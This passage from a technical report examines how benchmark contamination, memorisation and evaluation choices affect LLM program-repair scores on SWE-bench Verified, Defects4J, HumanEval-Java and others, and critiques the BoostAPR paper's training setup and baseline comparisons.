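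Searching the training data for the answers cannot show that the model learned anything from a file it saw once among billions. The search is also impossible for most commercial models because their developers do not publish their training data.

### Measuring familiarity

If the data is secret but the model is openly available, an evaluator can test how predictable the benchmark's code is to it. The usual measure is negative log-likelihood. For each token in a file, the evaluator takes the probability p that the model gave to that token after reading everything before it, and calculates

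−ln(p)

The file's score is the average over its tokens. A token to which the model assigned probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one to which it assigned 0.4 adds 0.92. An average close to zero means that the model could reproduce the file almost exactly.

The second measure, 5-gram accuracy, directly tests whether the model can recite a file. The evaluator cuts the file off at several points, has the model continue from each one, and counts how often the model's next five tokens exactly match the original.

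Ramos and colleagues applied both measures to the corrected files in the benchmarks and, for comparison, to files from Java projects published in 2024.

| Model (year its training data ends) | Negative log-likelihood, Defects4J | Same, new projects | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | Same, new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B (2022) | 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 0.38 | 0.90 | 64% | 50% |
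| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.68 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.53 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |

The 48% for new projects reflects how much of any Java file is routine. Against that baseline, 82% is strong evidence of memorisation. CodeGen-Multi also reproduced twelve lines of the fixed file for bug 39 in Commons Lang word for word, including a developer's comment, when given the eleven lines before them.

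Ramos and colleagues conclude that newer models trained on more data memorise less. The results for Llama 3.1, which was trained on about fifteen times as many tokens as CodeGen-Multi, support this. But Gemma 2 27B is just as recent, and its accuracy is 14 points higher on Defects4J than on new code. Larger models can also memorise more. The two Llama models had the same training data, and the larger one reproduced more of every benchmark. A much larger model today may therefore still have memorised Defects4J.

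The result also depends on the code chosen for comparison. Llama 3.1 70B has a negative log-likelihood of 0.67 on GitBug-Java, which is much closer to its 0.53 on Defects4J than to its 1.03 on new projects. New projects may be less conventional than the mature libraries in the benchmarks. 5-gram accuracy can also miss memorisation because it counts a stray line break as an error. Llama 3.1 70B lost a match this way on a file from a Python benchmark, although the code was otherwise the same.

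A more basic limitation is that both measures describe whole files, while many fixes change one line. The gold patch for the SWE-bench task astropy-12907 replaces the value `1` with `right`, and Wu and colleagues found that such scores are nearly identical before and after the change. They tested four measures based on token probabilities, including plain likelihood, on tasks for which they knew whether the fix was in the training data. They report AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen contaminated task above a randomly chosen clean one. Most values were around 0.5, the same as guessing. Plain likelihood was better at detecting whether the model had trained on a given project, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 for the Defects4J projects. Likelihood can therefore help show whether a model has trained on a project such as Commons Lang, but not whether it has seen the fix for a particular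 bug.

### Separating seen from unseen fixes

Wu and colleagues built a detector for models that return only text. It gives the model the beginnings of code snippets that recur in a project and counts how often the model completes them with a rare word that the context does not suggest. Enough hits indicate that the project was in the training data. The detector then checks whether the benchmark's fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended and, if so, marks the task as contaminated. Its AUC was around 0.9 on three open models trained on The Stack.

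Wu and colleagues then recalculated the scores of the top ten SWE-bench Verified entries as of October 2025, using only the tasks that the detector marked as clean. For most of these entries, 174 of the 500 tasks remained. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.4% to 62.1%. These relative drops of 5.2% and 11.8% were the smallest and largest in the top ten. Older models lost far more, up to 42.5% for a model from 2023.

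Part of the drop is due to a harder mix of tasks. The clean set includes 25 of the 42 tasks that reviewers expected to take one to four hours, but only 57 of the 194 quickest ones. Code that needs a long repair is probably more likely to be rewritten later, which removes the fix. Weighting the clean results to match the full benchmark's difficulty mix shrinks TRAE's drop from 4.1 points to 1.2 and OpenHands's from 8.3 to 5.3. With 174 tasks, the margin of error on TRAE's clean score is about six points, so its adjusted drop could easily be noise.

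The detector also misses some contamination. A task counts as "clean" if its fix is no longer in the latest code, but the model may have read the fix in an old copy, the pull request or the release notes. For Defects4J, Wu and colleagues found about 10% of the fixes in The Stack only in outdated copies.

### Asking for the answer

An evaluator can also try to get the model to recite a fix. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw task-specific details out of the model under test. A judge model rated the answers, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the details itself.

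All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. One was the Django login task from the first section of this report. OpenAI supplied the identifier django-11451 and part of the issue's title, and GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the gold patch's condition exactly:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines before the fallback to another login field, where they would break logins on some sites. It had memorized the wording of the fix but not its position. The prompt also mentioned a username of `None`, from which a good programmer could have guessed the condition. Gemini 3 Flash is a clearer case because, given only the identifier django-11099, it produced the corrected pattern that Django uses to check usernames.

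OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted them in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and had people check its answers for details that the prompt had not supplied. Every model they tested gave such details on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled specific patch or test content on more than 18%. The first figure includes answers that only named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well could work out from the issue. Without the same test on recent issues to show how often a model guesses correctly, the 18% is the safer figure.

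A model may have seen a fix even if it can't recite it or gets a low score. *ASAD* (2026), which describes a debugging agent, argues that memorised solutions would have produced near-perfect repair rates on Defects4J, whereas the agent's best rate was 32.5%. But a model can remember only some fixes, or know a fix and put it in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all the top ten systems had failed even though the fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of these tasks, the systems had not found the right part of the code.

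### Using newer bugs

Testing on bugs fixed after a model's training data ends avoids most of these problems. GitBug-Java was built for this purpose, with fixes from January to October 2023. SWE-rebench serves the same purpose for repository-level tasks by continually adding recent GitHub issues.

This protection lasts only until models with later cutoffs are released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives both models a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so they could have seen every fix in GitBug-Java. They could also have seen tasks in SWE-rebench's March 2026 set, which was new to the models released before it. An evaluator should therefore compare the date of each fix with the model's cutoff. If the developer has not published a cutoff, Wu and colleagues assume it was three months before the model's release.

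A new bug can also come from a project whose other code was in the model's training data. Between 39% and 61% of GitBug-Java's projects are in The Stack, a public dataset used to train code models, depending on the version. The advantage this gives a model is legitimate in one sense, since a developer who has worked on a project for years also fixes its bugs faster, but the score may not predict performance on a company's private code.

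The main difficulty with testing on newer bugs is that other differences between old and new bugs can also affect the score. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the March 2026 tasks. That gap might come from memorization, harder tasks or less familiar projects. Comparing a benchmark with a disguised copy of itself avoids this problem because the bugs stay the same.

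### Disguising the code

In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) rewrote the buggy functions in Defects4J and GitBug-Java without changing their behavior. They renamed variables, turned `for` loops into `while` loops and replaced conditions such as `a > b` with `b < a`. They then prompted each of seven models with a function and a failing test, ten times using the original function and ten times using the rewritten version.

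| Model | Benchmark | Bugs counted | Success, original | Success, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Defects4J | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | Defects4J | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Defects4J | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| StarCoder2 7B | Defects4J | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GitBug-Java | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | GitBug-Java | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% |

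Results dropped on the old benchmark but not on the new one, which is consistent with models having partly memorized Defects4J. For the open models, the drop was also largest on the files with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which are the ones most familiar to the model.

However, De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that the model had solved at least once in their original form, which exaggerates the drop. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a certain bug on each prompt, it will solve the bug at least once in ten prompts about 40% of the time, and in those cases its average success rate will be about 12.5%. On the next ten prompts its average will fall back to 5%, even if the code is unchanged. StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1% looks much like this. The effect is small for bugs that a model solves nearly every time, so the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more reliable. Running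 the original bugs a second time would measure the bias.

*CausalRepair* (2026) instead uses a disguised copy of Defects4J to compare repair systems. Its own system fixed 289 of the rewritten bugs, the earlier system ReinFix fixed 200, and DeepSeek-V3 alone fixed 97. The paper treats the copy as safer partly because it came out after DeepSeek-V3's training data ended, but the underlying fixes are no newer than those in the original benchmark. The system's large lead over DeepSeek-V3 alone still suggests that the method helps. A drop in score from the original bugs to the rewritten ones would be a sign of memorisation, so an evaluator should report both scores for each system.

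#### A whole repository in disguise

Chen and colleagues disguised entire SWE-bench Verified projects, with four kinds of change:

1. A language model rewrites the issue text, and a second model and a human engineer check that the meaning is the same.
2. A translation layer renames the project's files, classes and functions as the agent sees them. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The layer translates the agent's commands back, so the real code runs unchanged.
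3. Functions and methods appear in a different order within the files that the gold patch edits.
4. The code around the bug appears in a different but equivalent form.

For the third and fourth changes, they ran the benchmark's tests to confirm that the bug was still present and nothing else had broken. They gave all the models the same simple scaffold and ran each on three differently disguised versions of every task.

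| Model | Original | All four changes | Drop in points | Drop from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | Not tested |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so Gemini's larger drop does not show that it relies on memory more than the other models do. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewriting the issue text made little or no difference.

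Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on familiar names. One objection is that renaming makes the search harder for anyone, because it replaces a partly descriptive name such as `QuerySet` with a misleading one such as `LedgerSuite`. On one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but produced the same patch. For the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues analysed by type, more than 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the project.

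To test whether renaming itself makes repair harder, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If renaming made repair harder, the score should have fallen here too.

But 110 tasks are too few for that conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of the tasks it had been solving when they were disguised. The same percentage loss on the new tasks would be four or five out of 19, and McNemar's test cannot detect a difference smaller than six. So the test could find no change even if renaming were as harmful on new tasks as on old ones. Chen and colleagues also ran this check with only one model.

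The amount of work the agent did is better evidence. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions and read 255% more input tokens on SWE-bench Verified, but only 8% more actions and 22% more tokens on the new tasks. If the new names were confusing in themselves, they should have slowed the agent down on both sets. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from losing names that the model already knew.

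However, a model can learn from Django's documentation that `QuerySet` is in the database code, without having seen any SWE-bench solution. The disguise removes this knowledge along with any memory of the patch, so the 6.0 to 14.4 points are not an estimate of how much contamination inflates the scores. Disguising both old and recent Django bugs would separate the two effects, because the model would know the project in both cases but could have seen only the old fixes.

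### A score above the apparent ceiling

A high score can also be a sign of contamination. If OpenAI's audit was right that about 82 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks are extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written, the other tasks make up only about 84% of the benchmark, and a model that scores well above that may have seen the answers.

R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, the highest score for the benchmark in its table compiled from Anthropic's documents. The score comes from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's September card for the next versions has sections on SWE-bench Pro and two other variants but none on SWE-bench Verified.

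A score of 95.5% is about 477 tasks. Only 418 tasks are not flawed, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 59 of the 82 flawed tasks.

Memory is one explanation, and OpenAI found direct evidence of it in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This information probably came from Django's release notes, so a model may be able to pass an unfair test without having seen the gold patch.

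The other explanation is that the auditors were too strict. They selected tasks on which an older model, o3, had often failed, and judged what a solver could reasonably work out from the issue. A stronger model might work out more. The pylint task from the section on grading requires a function called `get_annotation`. The test also imports a function called `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming style could plausibly choose the required name. A thorough model might also fix related problems that the issue does not mention, and so pass tests that check for more than the issue requests.

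The audit's categories give a rough way to weigh the two. By its percentages, 49 of the 82 tasks have tests that require particular implementation details, 26 have tests for functionality the issue doesn't mention, and seven have other faults. Even if Mythos 5 passed all 33 tasks in the last two groups by being thorough, it must have passed at least 26 of the 49 that require particular details. Some of those details are easy to guess, but a model is unlikely to guess correctly on more than half of these tasks without any memory of the projects' later code. Memory therefore probably contributed, though the total score doesn't show how much. An evaluator with the patches could check whether they contain names that appear in neither the issue nor the old code, and whether the model still chooses those names when the project is disguised.

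Contamination does not account for most of the score. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, removing the contaminated tasks lowered the strongest recent models' scores the least. But any points above about 84% must come from tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered unfair, so a lead in that range is poor evidence that a model is better at repair.

### Whether HumanEval-Java is still clean

The planted bugs in HumanEval-Java were new to every model that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2023, but the Python exercises it was adapted from had been public since 2021. A model's training data could therefore have included descriptions of what each function should do.

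The benchmark has been public since 2023, with the buggy and correct versions of every program side by side. Jiang and colleagues' argument that training data rarely contains both versions therefore does not hold for their own benchmark. Any model with training data from after the benchmark's release may have been trained on it, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the 2024 model that BoostAPR is built on.

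There is little direct evidence on whether models have seen the answers to HumanEval-Java. Ramos and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and De Koning and colleagues did not test that benchmark. De Koning and colleagues cite work by Bradbury and More, who generated new variants of the original Python exercises from templates and found that models consistently scored lower on the variants. This suggests that models have partly memorised the Python exercises, but it does not measure how much they remember of the Java bugs.

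HumanEval-Java can therefore no longer be called clean for current models, and an evaluator who uses it should state when the model's training data ends. Changing what the programs should do is a better test than planting new bugs in the same 164 programs, because a model that remembers a correct program can write it out whatever the bug is. In `strongest_extension`, for example, an evaluator could make lowercase letters count for an extension and capitals against it, change the description and tests to match, and then plant a bug elsewhere in the function. A model that recites the published solution would restore the old rule and fail the new tests.

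## Training on one benchmark and testing on others

Developers of a repair system rarely control its base model's pretraining data, but they do choose the data for later repair training. Many train on one benchmark and test on others to find out whether the system has learned to repair code in general or only the kind of bug it was trained on. The results can depend on how they separate training tasks from test tasks, which tasks they use to choose the settings, and whether the system gets the same kind of input on every benchmark.

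### Choices to make before training

The weakest way to separate training data from test data is to remove only the test tasks. A system could then train on 100 Django issues and be tested on 100 others, where its knowledge of Django's layout and conventions would help. Removing whole projects takes away that advantage. A cutoff date is stricter still, because a change in one project affects the code of others. If Django renames a function, projects that depend on Django soon use the new name, so a model trained on their later code can learn part of the fix without seeing any Django code.

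In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a model on GitHub pull requests from 2015 to August 2024, excluding every project in SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in 2023, so the training and test tasks are separate by project but not by date.

A copy of a project often includes its Git history, the record of all its commits, and an agent that can run commands may find the fix there. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, deleted every commit, tag and branch made after each task's starting point when they collected training data from an agent. Doing the same makes sense in testing.

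Training also involves settings, such as when to stop and how heavily to penalise a badly formatted answer. Researchers usually try several values and keep the best. If they compare the values on the test benchmark, its tasks influence the system even though it never trains on them, and the reported score will be a little too high. They can avoid this by comparing the values on a development set, a part of the training benchmark kept aside for this purpose. A development set works best if it contains whole projects that are missing from the rest of the training data, because the test will involve unfamiliar projects too.

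Input and output formats often differ between benchmarks. A system might read an issue on SWE-bench Verified, a failing test on Defects4J and a short function on HumanEval-Java, then answer with a diff on some benchmarks and complete code on others. Evaluators cannot always avoid this, since Defects4J has no issue text. But a low score on Defects4J may reflect unfamiliar input as much as harder bugs, so a report should describe the format used for each benchmark.

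### Java repair tools in 2019

Tools that involve no training can also do much better on a familiar benchmark. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* ran 11 Java tools on 2,141 bugs from five benchmarks, with a two-hour limit per attempt. Of the 24 tools it found in the literature, 22 had results on Defects4J. The table shows how many bugs at least one of the 11 tools patched, where a patch only had to pass the tests.

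| Benchmark | Bugs | Patched by at least one tool | Attempts that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J 1.2 | 395 | 187 (47%) | 21% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 12 (30%) | 4% |
| IntroClassJava (student programs) | 297 | 62 (21%) | 1% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 173 (15%) | 65% |
| Bears | 251 | 25 (10%) | 53% |

When the five benchmarks are compared separately, eight of the 11 tools did best on Defects4J. Cardumen and NPEFix did best on QuixBugs, and jMutRepair did best on the student programs. The researchers' conclusion that all 11 tools overfit Defects4J is therefore slightly too strong. Their statistical test pooled the other four benchmarks, and two thirds of the pooled bugs come from Bugs.jar.

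The researchers offered three possible explanations but did not test them. They thought the most likely was that developers had debugged their tools on Defects4J, so the tools ran more smoothly there. The error rates support this for Bears and Bugs.jar. On Bugs.jar, 200 attempts failed only because the command that started the tool was too long for the operating system. But errors can't explain why the tools patched a smaller share of the bugs in the other two benchmarks, where they crashed less often than on Defects4J.

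Alternatively, the way Just and colleagues built Defects4J may make its bugs easier to fix. They removed unrelated changes from each fix, so the buggy version already includes those changes. For example, the buggy version for bug 51 of the Closure compiler already contains a method called `isNegativeZero`, which holds part of the logic for the repair. The remaining explanation is that Defects4J has more bugs of the types these tools can fix.

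### SWE-Gym and BoostAPR's three stages

Unlike those tools, BoostAPR gets all its repair training from one benchmark, SWE-Gym. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe SWE-Gym in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They built it in the same way as SWE-bench, from 2,438 Python tasks in 11 projects. None of these projects is in SWE-bench, but the two benchmarks are not fully independent. Nearly a third of the SWE-Gym tasks come from pandas, a library for tables of data, and seaborn, one of the SWE-bench projects, is built on pandas. SWE-Gym's reference fixes are also larger, averaging 70 lines against 33 in SWE-bench.

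Li and colleagues used 80% of SWE-Gym for training and 20% for development. They checked that no identifier or patch from the test benchmarks appeared in the training data. The three stages of training were fine-tuning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repairs, training two scoring models on test results, and reinforcement learning with rewards from those two models.

Each fine-tuning example contained a diagnosis of the bug and the patch. Li and colleagues dropped examples longer than 28,000 tokens instead of cutting them short, so that the model would not learn from incomplete inputs. Of the two 7-billion-parameter scoring models, one scores a whole patch and the other scores each block of consecutive edited lines within it. In the third stage, the reward also penalizes output that is not a valid diff.

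The whole-patch model receives only the patch, without the issue or the surrounding code. The system resolved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 38.9% when the scoring model received the full context. Li and colleagues suspect that with the context, the scoring model learns to score patches for easy issues highly, regardless of the patches' quality.

The block-scoring model learns from test results. If a patch passes, all its blocks count as good. If it fails, the error message usually lists the functions that were running, and the blocks that changed those functions count as bad. These labels are noisy. In a manual check, people agreed with 82% of the labels taken directly from an error trace and 64% of those from a rougher rule about functions.

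In reinforcement learning, a formula converts the block scores into shares of the reward:

share of a block = e^(its score / 0.5) / (sum of e^(score / 0.5) over all blocks)

Suppose a patch changes two blocks that score 1.0 and 0.5, and the whole-patch model gives the patch a reward of 0.8. The first block gets e² / (e² + e¹) = 73% of the reward, or 0.58, and the second gets the remaining 27%, or 0.22. Each block's reward is divided equally among its tokens, and unchanged lines get none.

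This stage ran for 300 steps of 64 tasks each, or 19,200 tasks in all. If the training part of SWE-Gym has about 1,950 tasks, the model practised on each one roughly ten times. That gave it many chances to learn patterns specific to 11 projects, so results on other benchmarks are especially informative.

### Which benchmark improved most

Li and colleagues tested each version on four benchmarks. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on the first attempt.

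| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J 2.0 | HumanEval-Java | QuixBugs (Java) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8 | 11.3 | 64.0 | 90.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 23.4 | 14.9 | 73.1 | 92.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with whole-patch scores | 38.3 | 19.2 | 79.4 | 95.0 |
| Full system, with line-by-line credit | 40.7 | 24.8 | 84.5 | 95.0 |

The final system beat the base model on every benchmark. Readers may also want to know where the training helped most, and this depends on how they measure a gain. If b is the base model's score and f is the final score, both in percent, three common measures are:

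- gain in points = f − b
- ratio = f / b
- share of earlier failures removed = (f − b) / (100 − b)

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Ratio | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.9 | 2.29 | 28% |
| Defects4J | 13.5 | 2.19 | 15% |
| HumanEval-Java | 20.5 | 1.32 | 57% |
| QuixBugs | 5.0 | 1.06 | 50% |

SWE-bench Verified has the largest gain in points and the largest ratio, but HumanEval-Java has the largest share of failures removed. Defects4J is a close second by ratio and last by share of failures removed. Ratios make gains from a low starting score look large, while the share of failures removed makes gains from a high starting score look large. On QuixBugs, the 50% share of failures removed comes from fixing only two more bugs, as the score rose from 36 of 40 to 38.

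The odds ratio is less sensitive to the starting score. The odds of solving a task are the solved share divided by the unsolved share, and the odds ratio is the final odds divided by the base odds. It is 3.2 for SWE-bench Verified, 3.1 for HumanEval-Java, 2.6 for Defects4J and 2.1 for QuixBugs. By this measure, the training helped about equally on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the short Java functions in HumanEval-Java, and somewhat less on Defects4J.

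Authors can also switch between measures from one benchmark to the next. Li and colleagues say that the Defects4J score more than doubled, that the HumanEval-Java score rose by 20.5 points, and that the QuixBugs training closed "most of the remaining gap", although it closed exactly half. Reporting the two scores and the number of tasks lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

BoostAPR's 24.8% on Defects4J is 207 of 835 bugs, and its results for individual projects also add up to 207. The HumanEval-Java score of 84.5% is probably an average over several runs, because no whole number of tasks out of 164 rounds to that percentage.

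### How much of a gain comes from the answer format

A model can score badly because its answers are in the wrong format, and training may fix the format without improving the model's ability to repair code. Wei and colleagues measured this for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the base model of SWE-RL. They gave each model the files that the gold patch edits and asked for edits in a fixed format.

| Model | Answers in the correct format | SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved |
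|---|---|---|
| Base model, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Base model, most common of 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Sampling 20 answers and discarding the malformed ones raised the base model's score from 5.4% to 16.6% without any training. Reinforcement learning added 29.4 points measured from the first score and 18.2 points measured from the second. Both gains are large, but at least a third of the larger one comes from answering in the right format. The 16.6% score still understates the base model's ability, since more than half of its answers were still malformed.

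Li and colleagues do not report how many of their base model's patches applied cleanly. Some of BoostAPR's gain on SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J may therefore come from learning to write valid diffs, which the penalty in the third stage encourages. This is less likely on HumanEval-Java and QuixBugs, where the system outputs complete code. An evaluator can separate better formatting from better repair by reporting the share of valid answers before and after training.

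The starting score also depends on the scaffold. Pan and colleagues began with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but their base score on SWE-bench Verified was 7.0%, compared with 17.8% for BoostAPR. They ran the model as an agent in the OpenHands scaffold, where it repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of the tasks. After fine-tuning on 491 successful attempts by stronger models, it resolved 20.6%. That is 2.9 times the base score, against 2.3 times for BoostAPR, but the gain in percentage points is smaller (13.6 against 22.9). Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, because the two studies started from different base scores.

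### Comparing BoostAPR with earlier systems

Li and colleagues also compare BoostAPR with twelve earlier systems. They copied some of the scores from the original papers and ran the systems themselves to get the others. They describe the whole table as pass@1, but several of the copied scores measure something else.

| Baseline | Listed score | What the score counts | Another figure for the same system |
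|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym agent on SWE-bench Verified | 32.0% | The best of 16 attempts, as chosen by a trained model | 20.6% with one attempt |
| SWE-RL on SWE-bench Verified | 41.0% | The best of 500 patches, as chosen with generated tests | 34.8% with one patch and the right files given |
| RepairLLaMA on Defects4J | 17.2% | 144 correct repairs, divided by 835 | 23.4% if all 195 test-passing repairs count |
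| KNOD on Defects4J | 6.0% | Probably 50 correct repairs among the 444 newer bugs, divided by 835 | 14.6%, from 122 correct repairs among old and new bugs |

These problems bias the comparison both for and against BoostAPR. The SWE-Gym agent and SWE-RL look stronger than they would with one attempt. Ludwig and colleagues, for example, list the SWE-Gym agent at 20.6% on the same benchmark. RepairLLaMA and KNOD look weaker than they should.

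The RepairLLaMA row compares correct repairs with BoostAPR's 207 repairs that passed the tests. Counting test-passing repairs for both systems narrows the gap from 63 bugs to 12. Silva and colleagues gave RepairLLaMA the location of each bug and ten attempts to fix it, but did not try the 347 bugs outside their single-function set. BoostAPR had one attempt at each of the 835 bugs. Because of these differences, the totals don't show which system would fix more bugs under equal conditions.

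The score listed for KNOD, a tool that builds patches as syntax trees, has a different problem. KNOD correctly fixed 72 of the older Defects4J bugs and 50 of those added in version 2.0. The listed 6.0% matches 50 divided by 835, which includes the older bugs in the total but leaves out the 72 older repairs. This is the confusion over the label "Defects4J 2.0" described in the section on how the benchmarks were built. On the 444 newer bugs alone, KNOD would score 11.3%. KNOD was given each bug's location and could write up to 1,000 patches per bug, so none of these figures is a pass@1 score either.

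On HumanEval-Java, even the bugs are probably different. Li and colleagues say in their appendix that they started from the correct Java programs and planted bugs with automatic rules that delete a statement, replace an operator or change a boundary. Jiang and colleagues planted the original bugs by hand, often combining more than one change. Yet RepairLLaMA's score of 66.5% matches its 109 correct repairs of the original bugs, divided by 164. BoostAPR's 84.5% is therefore not evidence that it beats RepairLLaMA on this benchmark. Li and colleagues also describe the function-level scores as correct fixes, although they define a task as solved when the patch passes the tests.

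BoostAPR's result on SWE-bench Verified is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues do not explain how they select the relevant code snippets in its prompts for the test tasks. If the snippets come from the files that the gold patch edits, the closest comparison is SWE-RL's 34.8%, which also relied on the right files. If a search program picks them, BoostAPR solved a harder task than SWE-RL did in that test.

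Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons across different base models provide only context. They rely on a comparison in which every method starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trains on SWE-Gym and is evaluated on the same tests. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each patch relative to other patches for the same task, reached 36.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 16.4% on Defects4J. A method that trains on the model's own successful patches reached 37.5% and 17.6%. BoostAPR did better on both, with 40.7% and 24.8%. This controlled comparison is much better evidence for BoostAPR's training method than the table of earlier systems.

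Ludwig and colleagues later got a much higher score from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They trained it on about 300,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model that could not run the projects' code, then on 13,000 attempts by that stronger model with code execution. All the tasks were in Python. Their system resolved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and a version with only 7 billion parameters resolved 52.7%. Their system works as an agent and learned from far more data than BoostAPR, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning itself. It does show that BoostAPR's 40.7% was not close to the limit of its base model.

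### Which tasks picked the settings

Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of SWE-Gym for development but don't explain how they divided the tasks. If they divided them randomly, both parts would contain tasks from the same 11 projects, and the development score would not show how the system handles a new project.

They also compared settings on SWE-bench Verified, the main test benchmark. The table shows five of these comparisons, and the chosen setting scored 40.7% in each.

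| Setting | Chosen value | Next-best value and its score |
|---|---|---|
| Patches per task for training the scoring models | 4 | 8 (40.5%) |
| Unit that receives credit | Block of edited lines | Statement (40.3%) |
| Sharpness of the credit formula | 0.5 | 1.0 (39.8%) |
| Input to the whole-patch model | Patch only | Issue and patch (39.4%) |
| Training goal of the whole-patch model | Absolute scores and rankings | Absolute scores only (39.2%) |

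Li and colleagues do not say whether they made these choices on the development set or directly on SWE-bench Verified. The chosen value scored highest every time, twice by only one or two tasks. If they had chosen on separate data, at least one of these close comparisons could easily have gone the other way, which is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that they chose on SWE-bench Verified.

Picking the best-scoring settings could raise the score only slightly. In one comparison, the versions with and without line-by-line credit disagreed on 48 tasks. If other pairs of settings disagree about as often, the gap between two equally good settings has a standard deviation of √48, or about seven tasks (1.4 percentage points). Picking the best of four equally good settings would then raise the winner's score by about one point on average, and several such choices could add a little more. This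 would matter when comparing with SWE-RL's 41.0%, but not for a 22.9-point gain over the base model.

The other benchmarks are less exposed to this problem because most of the comparisons did not involve them. An evaluator who can keep only one benchmark completely out of development should choose the one the main claim depends on.

### When the training benchmark and the test benchmark disagree

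Researchers usually develop a system on one benchmark and hope that improvements will carry over to others. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how badly this can fail. They replaced the whole-patch model with BLEU as the reward. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a patch shares with the gold patch, so it rewarded the model being trained for imitating the developers' fix.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
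|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Reward for similarity to the gold patch | 35.6% | 13.8% |
| Same, with line-by-line credit | 36.8% | 15.1% |
| Reward based on test results | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Same, with line-by-line credit | 40.7% | 24.8% |

Compared with fine-tuning alone, the similarity reward raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 12.2 points and lowered the Defects4J score by 1.1 points, a loss of about nine bugs that may be noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it trailed the test-based reward by 2.7 points, which looks like a minor difference between two workable methods. On Defects4J, it trailed by 5.4 points and showed no gain over fine-tuning alone.

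One explanation is that the similarity reward teaches the model how Python developers tend to write patches, which helps on other Python projects but not on Java. The reward also penalises valid repairs that look different from the reference patch. Li and colleagues found that for 41% of the SWE-bench bugs their system fixed, its patch shared less than half of its tokens with the reference patch.

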